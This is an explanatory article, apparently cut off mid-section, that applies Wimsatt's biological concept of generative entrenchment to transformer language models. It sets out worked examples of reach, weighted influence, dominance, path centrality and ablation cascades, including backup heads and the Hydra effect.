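# Measuring How Much of a Trained Neural Network Depends on Its Individual Features and Circuits

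## What is generative entrenchment, and which parts of a network could it apply to?

Generative entrenchment is a measure of how much of a complex system depends on one of its parts. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology at the University of Chicago, developed the idea to explain why some features stay the same across whole branches of the animal kingdom while others vary between close relatives. He argued that when many other parts depend on a part, most changes to it damage the organism. Natural selection removes the damaged organisms, so the part persists.

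A neural network is also a system of parts that depend on one another. Its behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets through many small corrections that reduce the network's errors. Nobody designs the detailed inner workings that form during training, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each part does, which is called mechanistic interpretability. If Wimsatt's reasoning carries over, the parts of a network that support the most other parts should also be the hardest to change with further training. Whether this is true matters to anyone who wants to correct a trained network or know whether a correction will last. For now this is a hypothesis, and the biology gives reasons both to take it seriously and to doubt it.

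### The definition

Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, represent an organism as a directed graph, which is a set of nodes connected by arrows. The nodes stand for parts, processes or events. An arrow runs from one node to another when the presence or operation of the first has consequences for the second. Everything that can be reached by following the arrows from a node is downstream of it. The node's generative entrenchment is the magnitude of that downstream dependency.

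Wimsatt and Schank deliberately left "magnitude" open because it can be measured in more than one way. The simplest is to count the downstream nodes, which treats every causal link as equally important. They also tried other measures and got similar qualitative results. They count only characteristic effects, those common and systematic enough for natural selection to act on, so a freak consequence of a gene in a single animal doesn't add to that gene's entrenchment. The graph can also include nodes outside the body, such as a seasonal cue that an animal needs to develop normally.

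Wimsatt and Schank credit the zoologist Rupert Riedl with the first detailed arguments of this kind, in 1978, and note that the biologist Wallace Arthur had been developing a similar account since 1982. Wimsatt's own project began earlier, in the early 1970s. *Generative Entrenchment and Evolution* (Schank and Wimsatt, 1987) dates its start to 14 years before that paper. Wimsatt (2021), in *Engineering Design Principles in Natural and Artificial Systems*, extended the idea to technology, on the grounds that complex machines also grow by building older systems into newer ones, whose features then become fixed parts of the architecture. Biologists who study proteins use "entrenchment" more narrowly, for a mutation that later mutations have made hard to reverse, as in *Modeling Protein Evolution with Generative Models* (2026).

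### From dependence to conservation

Wimsatt illustrated the argument with a lock, adapting a thought experiment by Herbert Simon. Simon's lock has ten wheels with ten numbers on each. Guessing the whole combination at once means searching ten billion possibilities, but if each wheel clicks when it reaches its correct number, a hundred trials are enough. In Wimsatt's version, the "developmental lock", turning a wheel also changes the correct number for every wheel to its right. Working from left to right is still quick, but changing the first wheel after the others are set means solving all nine of them again.

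Suppose a random change to a node leaves each downstream node working with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. The chance that nothing downstream breaks is 95 per cent with one downstream node, about 60 per cent with ten (0.95 to the tenth power), and about 8 per cent with fifty. These figures are only illustrative, but Wimsatt and Schank describe a curve of the same shape. In the simplest models, where separate effects multiply, the probability that a change is an improvement falls exponentially with the number of downstream nodes, while the probability of serious harm rises.

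The exponential decline depends on the assumptions of randomness and independence. It disappears if a change disturbs all the downstream nodes in the same way, or none of them. Wimsatt and Schank therefore state their conclusions as tendencies. Parts that act early in development are more likely to be entrenched, because more of the organism is still to develop, and entrenched parts are less likely to change for the better. They use this to explain why, as the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer described in the nineteenth century, the general features of a large group of animals appear in the embryo before the features particular to a species.

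### The simulations

Wimsatt and Schank tested the argument on a model by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, whose results seemed to show that selection can conserve very little. Kauffman wanted to know how much of a gene network's wiring selection can maintain under constant mutation. His population held 100 circuits, each with 20 genes and 20 connections, all starting with the same ideal wiring. In every generation, each end of each connection had a .005 chance of moving to a random gene. Each ideal connection a circuit lost lowered its fitness by .05, which made it less likely to reproduce. After 1,000 generations, about 45 per cent of the ideal connections had disappeared. Kauffman concluded that selection cannot maintain a specific design in a large circuit, and that most properties of real gene networks must be ones that almost any randomly wired network would have.

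Wimsatt and Schank questioned the assumption that losing any good connection does equal harm. In one random network they discuss, the arrow from gene 5 to gene 3 leads no further, because no arrows leave gene 3. The arrow from gene 16 to gene 13 opens a path through genes 19, 14, 17, 5 and 3, with side branches along the way, so losing it should do more harm. They therefore repeated Kauffman's exercise, but made the harm from losing a connection increase with the number of nodes downstream of it. About half the good connections were still lost, almost the same as in Kauffman's version, but nearly all the losses were now among the less entrenched ones. Small differences in harm were enough to produce this result.

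The pattern was clearer in a larger model. Each circuit had 100 genes and 100 connections, divided into five classes of 20. Losing a connection reduced the circuit's fitness by .02, .03, .04, .05 or .06, depending on the connection's class. These reductions could now add up to more than 1 (in total they came to 4), and a circuit whose reductions reached 1 left no offspring. Over 2,000 generations, circuits kept about 70 per cent of their good connections, averaged across ten runs. The .02 and .03 classes declined throughout, while the .04 class hovered between 76 and 80 per cent. The .05 and .06 classes dipped at first, began to recover after about generation 50, and went nearly to fixation, meaning that almost every circuit in the population carried them.

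So a difference of a few hundredths in fitness loss separated connections that slowly vanished from those that became almost permanent. This happens because the proportional loss matters. A loss of .05 is 5 per cent of a circuit's fitness when that fitness is 1, but 10 per cent when it has fallen to .50. As the population loses its less important connections, average fitness drops, so losing any remaining connection does proportionally more harm, and selection preserves the important ones more strongly. In a further model with 248 connections, some of which had very little effect on fitness, connections whose loss reduced fitness by only .0125 survived better than those with losses of .02 or .03 in the smaller circuit. The fitness loss at which a part becomes safe therefore depends on what else the system can lose without too much harm.

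Populations occasionally lost even their most valuable connections. In one run of the 248-connection model, with a population of only ten, two of the eight most valuable connections disappeared through drift within 100 generations, and they did not both return until after generation 1,300. Only three other runs out of 100 lost and regained even one of these connections. Wimsatt and Schank point out that the double loss came very early, while the circuits were still in good enough condition to survive it. The same loss a few hundred generations later might have been fatal.

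These results support half of the argument, that selection preserves parts whose loss is harmful. They do not show that losing a part with many dependents is harmful, because Wimsatt and Schank built that in, as a rule in the first simulations and by directly assigning the harm of each loss in the larger models. They acknowledge that downstream dependence entered the first simulations only as a way of setting how harmful each loss was. The link between dependents and harm is very hard to check part by part in an organism, but it is routine to measure in a neural network, where a researcher can switch off a component, run the network on thousands of texts and record how much worse it performs.

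### Exceptions in biology

Wimsatt and Schank concede that their models leave out several complicating features of real organisms. If a gene exists in two copies, one can change while the other keeps working. The same holds for functional redundancy, where different parts can do the same job. Modularity also reduces entrenchment, because damage tends to stay within a group of parts that interact mainly with each other. The models also omit canalization, the tendency of development to reach the same end state despite disturbances. Wimsatt and Schank did not model how these factors combine, and say that doing so would take more theory and data.

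The evidence hardest to reconcile with generative entrenchment comes from early embryos. In many groups of animals, the early embryos of related species can differ a good deal, then converge on a similar form at an intermediate stage, and then diverge again. Biologists call this pattern the developmental hourglass, and its narrow middle is the stage at which the group's basic body plan is visible. Amphibians, sea squirts and sea urchins all include species whose early development differs from that of their relatives. If more of development depends on the earliest stages than on later ones, the earliest stages should vary least between species, and variation should increase steadily from there.

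Entrenchment easily explains the lower half of the hourglass, from the neck onwards. For the upper half, Wimsatt and Schank conjecture that early stages may well be entrenched within any one lineage, since interfering with them experimentally disrupts development, but that different lineages have evolved different ways of reaching much the same body plan, which canalization keeps stable at the neck. If so, early stages can vary between species even though later development depends strongly on them within each species. This is a reasonable suggestion, but it makes the theory a weaker guide to where change will occur, because a part with many later steps depending on it can still be replaced if the replacement has the same effect on what comes next.

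They mention the fruit-fly gene *bicoid*, which helps set up the front end of the embryo, as a case that seems to fit. The gene appears to have taken control of existing circuits, so a change deep in development left the downstream consequences intact. The older control links were then no longer needed and disappeared, so the change could not be reversed and became entrenched itself.

### The parts of a transformer

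The networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it produces a probability for every token that might come next. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector.

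The running total is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic that set much of the vocabulary of the field, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. A standard layer has an attention part and an MLP part, so that, leaving aside some rescaling of the numbers,

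stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output.

The final vector is therefore the original token vector plus everything the components have added. A contribution from the second layer is still in the sum at the fortieth layer unless a component in between has cancelled it, so a component can directly affect another many layers later.

An *attention head* moves information from one position in the text to another. At each position, it scores every position up to that point and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to mix information from those positions and adds the result to the stream at the current one. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head reads from is separable from what it copies, and that the heads in a layer work in parallel, each adding its output independently of the others. Researchers studying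 dependence can therefore remove a single head without removing the rest.

The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to produce a longer vector, typically about four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and uses a second matrix to return the result to the original size. The entries of the longer vector are called *neurons*. According to the mechanistic interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it or supply facts.

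Heads, MLPs and neurons are all candidates for nodes in Wimsatt's sense, with the advantage that the network's design already defines them. But neurons make poor nodes. A single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated things, and different parts of the network may rely on it for different reasons, so there is no simple answer to what depends on it. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that researchers have yet to establish for large language models.

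Researchers have therefore turned to *features*. A feature, in the common working sense, is a direction in the space of a network's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) that responds to a recognisable pattern, such as words of praise. It usually involves many neurons at once. The standard tool for finding features is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of the large one. The autoencoder converts each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Its training objective has two terms, the error of the reconstruction and a penalty on the total size of the entries in the list:

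objective = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the entries,

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty pushes most entries to zero on any given input, and the few that remain often have a recognisable meaning. A *transcoder* is a close relative. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same vector that it took in, while a transcoder takes in the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. It thus stands in for a step of computation, which makes it the better instrument for following how one feature gives rise to another.

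When the nodes are features, the list of nodes depends on the tool used to find them, a problem that genes have to a lesser degree, if at all. One autoencoder may contain several near-copies of a feature. In another, a specific feature may take over some of the cases that a more general one should respond to, so the general one fails to respond to them. Barez and colleagues advise treating any such set of features as one workable approximation among several. Both problems can seriously distort a count of dependents, because near-copies look like redundancy even if the network itself has none, and a general feature that has lost cases to a specific one will seem to support less than it does.

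A *circuit* is the network's counterpart to a piece of Wimsatt's graph. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's computation, in which the nodes are components or features and the arrows show the flow of information, and whose parts jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. In one respect the analogy works better for transformers than for genes, because "downstream" always has a definite meaning in a transformer. Its computation on a given text runs only forwards, whereas gene networks contain loops in which a gene lies downstream of itself.

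Every component in a transformer writes to the same stream, so every component in an earlier layer has a possible route to every component in a later one. If all these routes counted equally, the number of components downstream of a head would be the same for every head in a layer and would reflect only how early the layer comes. But many of the routes carry very little. An attention head works with a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can use slices that do not overlap. Elhage and colleagues show that multiplying the output weights of one component by the input weights of a later one gives "virtual weights", which describe how far the later component picks up what the earlier one has written. Each connection therefore needs a strength, and researchers have to choose how to measure it and where to set the cutoff before they can count what lies downstream.

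Components that look separate in a graph of the computation may still share weights. *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights* (2026) uses the term "weight entanglement" for cases where a network's learned functions depend on overlapping sets of weights, so that changing one function may alter others. Features are especially prone to this because they have no weights of their own in the original network. Altering a feature could therefore do damage in parts of the network that are not downstream of it.

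### Loss, training and ablation

To judge how much a component matters, we need a measure of how well the network performs. For language models this is the *loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, while guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. Small differences in loss are easiest to read as proportional changes in probability. If the loss rises by 0.1 nats, the geometric average of the probabilities given to the right tokens has fallen by about a tenth.

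Training lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step uses the gradient to find which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss on a batch of text, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. Developers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, at intervals so that researchers can examine the network at earlier stages. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset, to give it a new skill or change its behaviour.

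Training is the nearest counterpart to evolution, because it changes the weights over time. The counterpart to development is the processing of a single text through the layers, which the weights produce anew each time, much as genes produce a new embryo in each generation. "Early" can therefore mean either in an early layer or early in training. Wimsatt's argument about early development corresponds to early layers. A component that formed early in training may be in a late layer, with very little downstream of it.

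*Ablation* is the removal of a component's contribution while the rest of the network runs as usual. The researcher lets the network process a text, replaces the output of one head, neuron or feature with something uninformative, and lets the later layers carry on from there. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on a different text from which the relevant information is missing. The effect of the ablation is the difference in performance:

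effect = performance of the intact network − performance with the component replaced.

A component is necessary for a behaviour to the extent that the behaviour degrades when the component is removed. The reverse test keeps the component and replaces everything else, to see whether the component is sufficient. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour. One reason is that many behaviours use several redundant pathways, as in the first of the biological exceptions.

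### Dependence and resistance

Researchers freeze the weights to measure how much of the network depends on a component. To find out whether the component is hard to change, they have to train the network further and see whether the component keeps its function, or how much training it takes to alter it.

Wimsatt and Schank observe that developmental geneticists commonly infer that a trait is causally central because it is conserved, and that it will be conserved because it is central. They regard this as a good default for the later stages of development. In a neural network, the same inference would assume the link between conservation and centrality that is in question, and it would be unnecessary because both can be measured.

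The number of dependents a component has may not predict how much fine-tuning changes it. A component with many dependents might be easy to alter, because fine-tuning usually adjusts many components together in directions that reduce the loss, whereas a mutation changes one connection at random. The parts downstream can then change along with the component they rely on. A component with few dependents might hardly change, either because its weights also serve another function that the new data still use, or because changing it would not reduce the loss on the new data. Surviving fine-tuning is therefore a sign of entrenchment only if the training put substantial pressure on the component to change, and components with fewer dependents did change under the same pressure.

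## How can dependency depth be defined as a number?

Wimsatt and Schank left open how to measure the magnitude of downstream dependency. In a neural network, it can be defined exactly in several ways. Each definition is meant to measure dependency depth, a general term for how much other components rely on a given one and through how many successive steps. The definitions give different results often enough that the choice between them can determine which component counts as more entrenched.

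A network of six components can illustrate this. Component A feeds B and C, which both feed D. D feeds E and F, which produce the output.

### Counting what lies downstream

Downstream reach is the number of components you can get to from a given one by following the arrows. It is 5 for A, 3 for B and C, 2 for D, and 0 for E and F. Reach doesn't account for the strength of the arrows, so B and C score the same even if nearly all of D's input comes from B. The count also depends heavily on the cutoff for ignoring weak arrows.

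Reach also assumes that dependence carries along a chain: if D depends on B, and E depends on D, then E depends on B. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this often fails, and gives an example from the philosophy of causation. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it. Something similar happens in a network when a component strengthens a later one and also triggers another mechanism that cancels the later one's effect. Dependence is sure to carry along the chain if the first component can push the middle one to any of its possible values and every path to the last one runs through the middle one. Mueller expects these conditions to be rare for heads, neurons and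 features, because each takes input from many others and many routes bypass it. Reach is therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of components that a change affects.

Chain depth is the number of arrows in the longest chain of dependencies that starts at a component. It is 3 for A, 2 for B and C, 1 for D, and 0 for E and F. It ignores breadth, so a component that directly feeds a thousand others has a chain depth of 1 if none of them feeds anything further. A single weak arrow can also increase a component's chain depth.

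Layer number is easy to look up, but it is a poor substitute for dependency depth because it gives only a component's distance from the input and the maximum length of the chain that can follow. With two steps per layer, a component five layers from the end can start a chain of at most about ten steps, and it may start none. The output of a head in layer 2 may go unused until the final prediction, while a head in layer 20 may start a chain of a dozen steps. The counts above would be the same if A were in layer 3 of a forty-layer network and D were in layer 30.

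Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, found that the length of the paths through a model's computation depends on the kind of transcoder used to trace it. They traced an 18-layer model with per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to one layer, and with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to every later layer. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with the per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. The per-layer graph included a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in layer 1. The shorter path isn't necessarily more accurate. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced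 each other over several layers. If the model really does this, the cross-layer graph leaves it out.

### Weighted influence

Weighted influence accounts for the strength of each arrow. The strengths come from an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each active component affects each later one on a given input. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every arrow's weight (or set the negative ones to zero), then scale the weights coming into each node so that they sum to 1. They put the results in a matrix A (unrelated to component A in the example), where the entry in row *t* and column *s* is the share of *t*'s input that comes directly from *s*.

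The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Multiplying the matrix by itself adds up these products:

A²(*t*, *s*) = sum over every intermediate node *m* of A(*t*, *m*) × A(*m*, *s*).

This is the combined strength of all the two-step paths from *s* to *t*. In the same way, A³ covers the three-step paths, and so on. The influence through paths of every length is therefore A + A² + A³ + …

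The sum comes to an end, because the computation only runs forwards. If the longest path has *k* steps, every power of A above the *k*th is zero. Now multiply I + A + A² + … + Aᵏ by I − A, where I is the identity matrix. Everything cancels except I − Aᵏ⁺¹, and the last term is zero, so the product is simply I. The series that begins with I is therefore the inverse of I − A, and subtracting I gives

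A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

This form appears in the Anthropic paper and lets a computer calculate each node's influence on every other node without listing the paths.

Adding up a component's column gives its total influence on everything downstream. Suppose D takes 0.7 of its input from B and 0.3 from C, and every other component has only one source of input. D then has an influence of 1 on each of E and F, for a total of 2. B has an influence of 0.7 on each of D, E and F, for a total of 2.1, and C has an influence of 0.3 on each, for a total of 0.9. A's total is 5. These totals can also be calculated by working backwards. A component's influence is the sum, over its direct dependents, of the share it supplies multiplied by one plus the dependent's own influence. For B, this is 0.7 × (1 + 2) = 2.1.

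Ameisen and colleagues instead use the matrix to score each node only by its influence on the output tokens, averaged with each token weighted by the probability the model gives it. If E and F are the outputs, A and D both score 1, B scores 0.7 and C scores 0.3. The column total is closer to Wimsatt's idea because it also counts dependents inside the network, while the output score is closer to measuring how much the behaviour relies on the component.

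Both versions lose information when the weights are scaled. If a component has only one input, that input gets a share of 1, even if it is very weak. Taking absolute values also makes two inputs that cancel each other look like two strong contributions. Even so, influence predicts the effects of ablation fairly well. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, the rank correlation between a feature's influence on a later feature and the resulting change in that later feature was 0.72. They held the attention patterns fixed, so this figure excludes any effect a feature has by changing them.

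### What breaks when a component is removed

Knowing that B supplies 0.7 of D's input is not enough to predict what happens to D without B. If D needs both inputs to work, removing B breaks D, which in turn breaks E and F, so three other components fail. If either input is enough, removing B breaks no other components. The arrows and weights are the same in both cases. Only the way D combines its inputs differs, and neither reach nor weighted influence captures that.

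A researcher can test for the difference by measuring load, the rise in the network's loss when a component is removed. Suppose E and F each have a load of 0.1 nats, and the other components affect the loss only through these two. B's load is then 0.2 nats with both-input dependence and zero with either-input dependence. Load doesn't measure how many components depend on the one removed. With both-input dependence, A, B, C and D all have a load of 0.2 nats, although their reach runs from 5 down to 2, and E has a load despite having no dependents. Load also varies with the texts used for the test, since a component that matters only for French will seem useless on English.

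Because load depends on the final output, it can miss dependents inside the network. Mueller re-examined a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. In the original graph, a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence had no inputs, because the method kept only components with a measurable effect on the prediction. Mueller then measured effects on that feature instead and found that features for particular numbers in layer 0 fed features for sequences of numbers in layer 1, which fed features for increasing sequences in layer 2.

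Dominance is a concept from the analysis of computer programs. A component dominates a later one if every path from the network's input to the later one passes through it. In the example, A dominates the other five components, D dominates E and F, and B and C dominate nothing, because each offers a way around the other. The number of components that a component dominates is the number that fail without it if each needs only one surviving input. Reach is the number that fail if each needs all of its inputs, so the real damage lies between the two numbers.

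| Component | Reach (others broken if all inputs are needed) | Chain depth | Total influence | Others dominated (others broken if any input is enough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B ranks above D by reach and below it by dominance. No single number can show which is more entrenched, because B has more components downstream, while D is the one those components cannot function without. An experiment on entrenchment therefore needs at least one measure of how much lies downstream of a component and one of how necessary the component is.

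*Efficient keystone species identification strategy based on tabu search*, a study of food webs, handles the cases in between by treating a species as extinct once its remaining share of food falls to a threshold or below. With a threshold of zero, a species survives if any of its prey remains, which is either-input dependence. Higher thresholds come closer to requiring every input. In the example, removing B leaves D with 0.3 of its input and removing C leaves it with 0.7, so at a threshold of 0.5, D needs B but not C.

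### How common redundancy is

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for both kinds of dependence in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They call the two kinds AND and OR gates, and add a third, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes its own amount. They used two opposite tests to tell the gates apart. In the first, they ran the model on a normal text and replaced a connection's value with its value from an altered text. This detects AND inputs, because spoiling one is enough to stop the gate, but misses OR inputs, because the other input still works. In the second, they started from the altered text and restored one connection at a time to its normal value, which detects OR inputs but misses AND inputs. Both tests detect ADDER inputs.

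They then removed one or two connections of each type while the model completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. Some of this was bound to happen, since they had classified connections as OR partly because removing one at a time had little effect. Less predictably, OR gates almost always combined components with the same function, while AND gates typically combined components with different functions. This is what one would expect if the OR inputs are backups for each other.

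It is still unclear how much of a network works this way. Chen and colleagues found that ADDER gates contributed considerably more to the output than the other two types. With one search method they found nearly equal numbers of the three types, but with another they found far more ADDER connections. Mueller expects that several causes of one effect will usually add up, in which case removing components one at a time would still reveal most of them. True either-input dependence is harder to find because components have to be removed together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and testing every larger combination is infeasible. Some backups become active only after the first component is removed, which is a form of self-repair.

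*Googling Food Webs* (Allesina and Pascual, 2009) compared several measures of a species' importance under pure redundancy, where a species dies out only when it has lost all its food sources. In 12 published food webs of 25 to 124 species, Allesina and Pascual removed species one at a time, always taking the one that a given measure ranked highest, and recorded how quickly the web collapsed. They compared each order of removal with the best one found by an extensive computer search. Ranking by number of connections never matched it, while ranking by dominance matched it in more than half the webs. A measure adapted from Google's ranking of web pages, in which a species is important if important species depend on it, matched it in 11 webs, and in all 12 after they deleted links that made no difference to survival.

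That measure uses essentially the same backwards calculation as total influence. It beat dominance, even though dominance gives the exact damage from any single removal when one input is enough. Where most species have alternative food, dominance is zero for many of them and so can't rank them, but influence still can. A component's influence can therefore help predict the damage when others are removed too, even if removing it alone does no immediate harm. It is an open question whether this holds for language models, since their components rarely fail outright.

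### Path centrality and the hourglass

Reach never increases along a chain, so it always ranks the start of a chain at least as high as the middle. A measure that can peak in the middle comes from Sabrin and Dovrolis (2016), in *The Hourglass Effect in Hierarchical Dependency Networks*. They define the path centrality of a node as the number of complete paths through it, from the network's sources (nodes with no inputs) to its targets (nodes that feed nothing further):

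path centrality = paths from sources to the node × paths from the node to targets.

In the example there are four complete paths. One path leads to A and four lead onwards, so A scores 4. Two lead to D and two lead onwards, so D also scores 4. B, C, E and F score 2 each. Sabrin and Dovrolis prefer this score to betweenness, a common measure that counts only the shortest paths, and to Katz centrality, which gives long paths less weight. A component in many long chains would score too low on either.

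They use path centrality to find a network's core, the smallest set of nodes that covers nearly all the paths. Finding it exactly is computationally hard, so they repeatedly take the node with the highest score, remove it and recalculate. Where several nodes lie on exactly the same paths, as A and D do, one is enough. They then compare the core with that of a flattened network, in which every source connects directly to the targets it used to reach:

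hourglass score = 1 − (core size ÷ core size of the flattened network).

The example scores 0 because A alone covers every path in both versions. If three new sources fed A, A would still cover every path in the original network, but the flattened network would need two nodes (E and F). The score would then rise to 0.5. A score near 1 means a few intermediate nodes connect many inputs to many outputs, like the waist of an hourglass.

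The six real networks they studied, which included software, metabolism and court citations, scored between 0.75 and 0.89. In OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login with about 1,300 functions, 80 per cent of the paths went through just three functions, which send network packets, receive them and run commands. But only 35 per cent of the functions lay upstream or downstream of these three. Path counts multiply wherever a network branches, so a small, densely connected region can account for most of the paths even when most of the components are on none of them.

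Sabrin and Dovrolis cite earlier work suggesting that modules at the waist change less over evolution than those near the inputs or outputs. This pattern fits the developmental hourglass better than reach does, but it is a different hypothesis from Wimsatt's, because a component's path centrality reflects what it depends on as well as what depends on it.

Applying this to a neural network requires taking the weights into account, because in a fully connected network every input reaches every output by the same number of paths. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, used related measures on small networks, multiplying the sizes of the weights along each path and adding up the results. In one test, two outputs depended on one pair of inputs and the other two on a separate pair. The path weights reflected this separation in networks with one hidden layer, but not in those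 with two or three. In another test, the task needed only three intermediate units followed by two, but the networks spread the path weight so evenly that covering 90 per cent of it took nearly every unit in each layer.

The expected structure appeared only after repeated rounds of removing units and connections and retraining what was left. Estimated load determined which units to remove. It is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to a unit's activation, multiplied by the activation. This method worked on logic problems and simple tasks with handwritten digits, but it changes the network it is meant to measure. The neat dependencies in the pruned network may not have existed in the original, where many units could have shared the same work.

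### The choice of component

Each of these measures also depends on what counts as one component. Suppose a new tool splits D into two near-copies, each fed by B and C and each feeding E and F. A's reach rises from 5 to 6 and B's from 3 to 4. If E and F draw equally on the two copies, B's total influence rises from 2.1 to 2.8. D dominated E and F, but neither copy does, and each copy lies on only half of the complete paths. Chain depth stays the same, though it would rise if the tool split D into two successive steps. Merging components has the opposite effect. If B and C were merged, the combined component would dominate D, E and F, and the graph would no longer show their redundancy.

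The count depends on what the researcher treats as a node, even though the network stays the same. If the nodes are heads, MLP blocks or neurons, the count for a component includes everything that relies on any of its functions. Features separate these functions better, but the researcher chooses how many features to train. Ameisen and colleagues trained sets of between 300,000 and 10 million for the same 18-layer model. They often found several features playing one role, such as three that responded to the word "digital" in different capitalizations and contexts. On a prompt where only the word's first letter mattered, they treated the three as a single unit. They grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried was adequate, and the right groups can differ from one prompt to the next.

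Measures based on the output are less sensitive to such splits. When D splits in two, A and B keep the same load and the same influence on E and F. Only the scores of the two copies differ from D's. Reach and total influence, by contrast, can be compared only between components from the same set, identified with the same tool.

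## What does removing a component reveal about what depends on it?

Reach and influence show which components could rely on a given one. To find out which do, a researcher can ablate the component and record how the rest of the network changes. The pattern of changes in later components is an ablation cascade. It should be the most direct measurement of dependence, but in language models some later components offset the loss, so the output can change little even when much has changed inside the network.

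### The steps of a cascade

A small invented network illustrates the procedure. It gives each possible next token a logit, a raw score that is later converted into a probability. Component P adds 1.0 to the logit of the right answer, and three later components respond to P. A relay passes on P's signal and adds another 0.6. A suppressor lowers the logit of whichever answer is ahead, here by 0.4. A backup adds nothing while P is active but adds 0.5 when P is missing. The intact network therefore gives the right answer a logit of 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.4 + 0 = 1.2.

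After choosing P, the researcher has to choose a replacement for its output. Zero is simple, but P may never output zero on real text. P's mean output is less arbitrary, but it can also fall between the values P actually takes. A resampled value is realistic because it is P's output on another text. But it brings in information from that text, and results vary between draws, so the researcher has to average over many of them.

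The researcher then runs the network on the same text with and without P, recording every later component. Without P, the relay and the suppressor lose their input and drop to zero, while the backup rises to 0.5. The logit falls from 1.2 to 0.5.

Finally, the researcher keeps P ablated and restores one later component at a time to its output from the intact run, recalculating everything after it. If the logit rises, that component had been passing on some of the damage, and if the logit falls, its response had been limiting the damage.

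| Component | Contribution with P | Contribution without P | Logit without P if this component is restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0 | – |
| Relay | 0.6 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Suppressor | −0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Backup | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Whole network | 1.2 | 0.5 | – |

The effects of real restorations don't add up this neatly. If a second relay took its input from the first, restoring the first would also partly restore the second, and adding their separate scores would count part of the damage twice.

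All three later components are downstream of P, but only the relay's response makes the output worse. Entrenchment depends on the damage a change causes, so a measure of the cascade has to include whether each change worsens the output as well as how many components change.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) borrows three definitions from the theory of causation. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when everything downstream can change in response, which for P is −0.7. The direct effect is the change when the researcher replaces P's output but holds every other component at its intact value, which gives −1.0. The indirect effect is the change when P keeps its intact value but the other components take the values they had after the ablation. The logit is then 1.0 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the indirect effect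 is +0.3.

Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. The same is nearly true of logits in a transformer, because every component adds its output to the residual stream and the only nonlinear step between the stream and the logits is a final rescaling. A researcher can therefore calculate a component's direct effect without ablating it, by measuring how far its output points in the direction that raises the correct token's logit.

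The indirect effect reflects dependence, but its net value is a poor measure of it because gains in some downstream components can offset losses in others. In the example, the relay lost 0.6 and the other two components compensated with a combined 0.9, so the net indirect effect of +0.3 doesn't show the relay's loss.

### The Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed this kind of compensation in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. Some attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, others, which they called backup heads, did more of the copying. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step, so that the network would benefit from having backups.

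McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they ablated every attention and MLP layer in turn, using resampled values from 15 other prompts. They compared each later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after the ablation.

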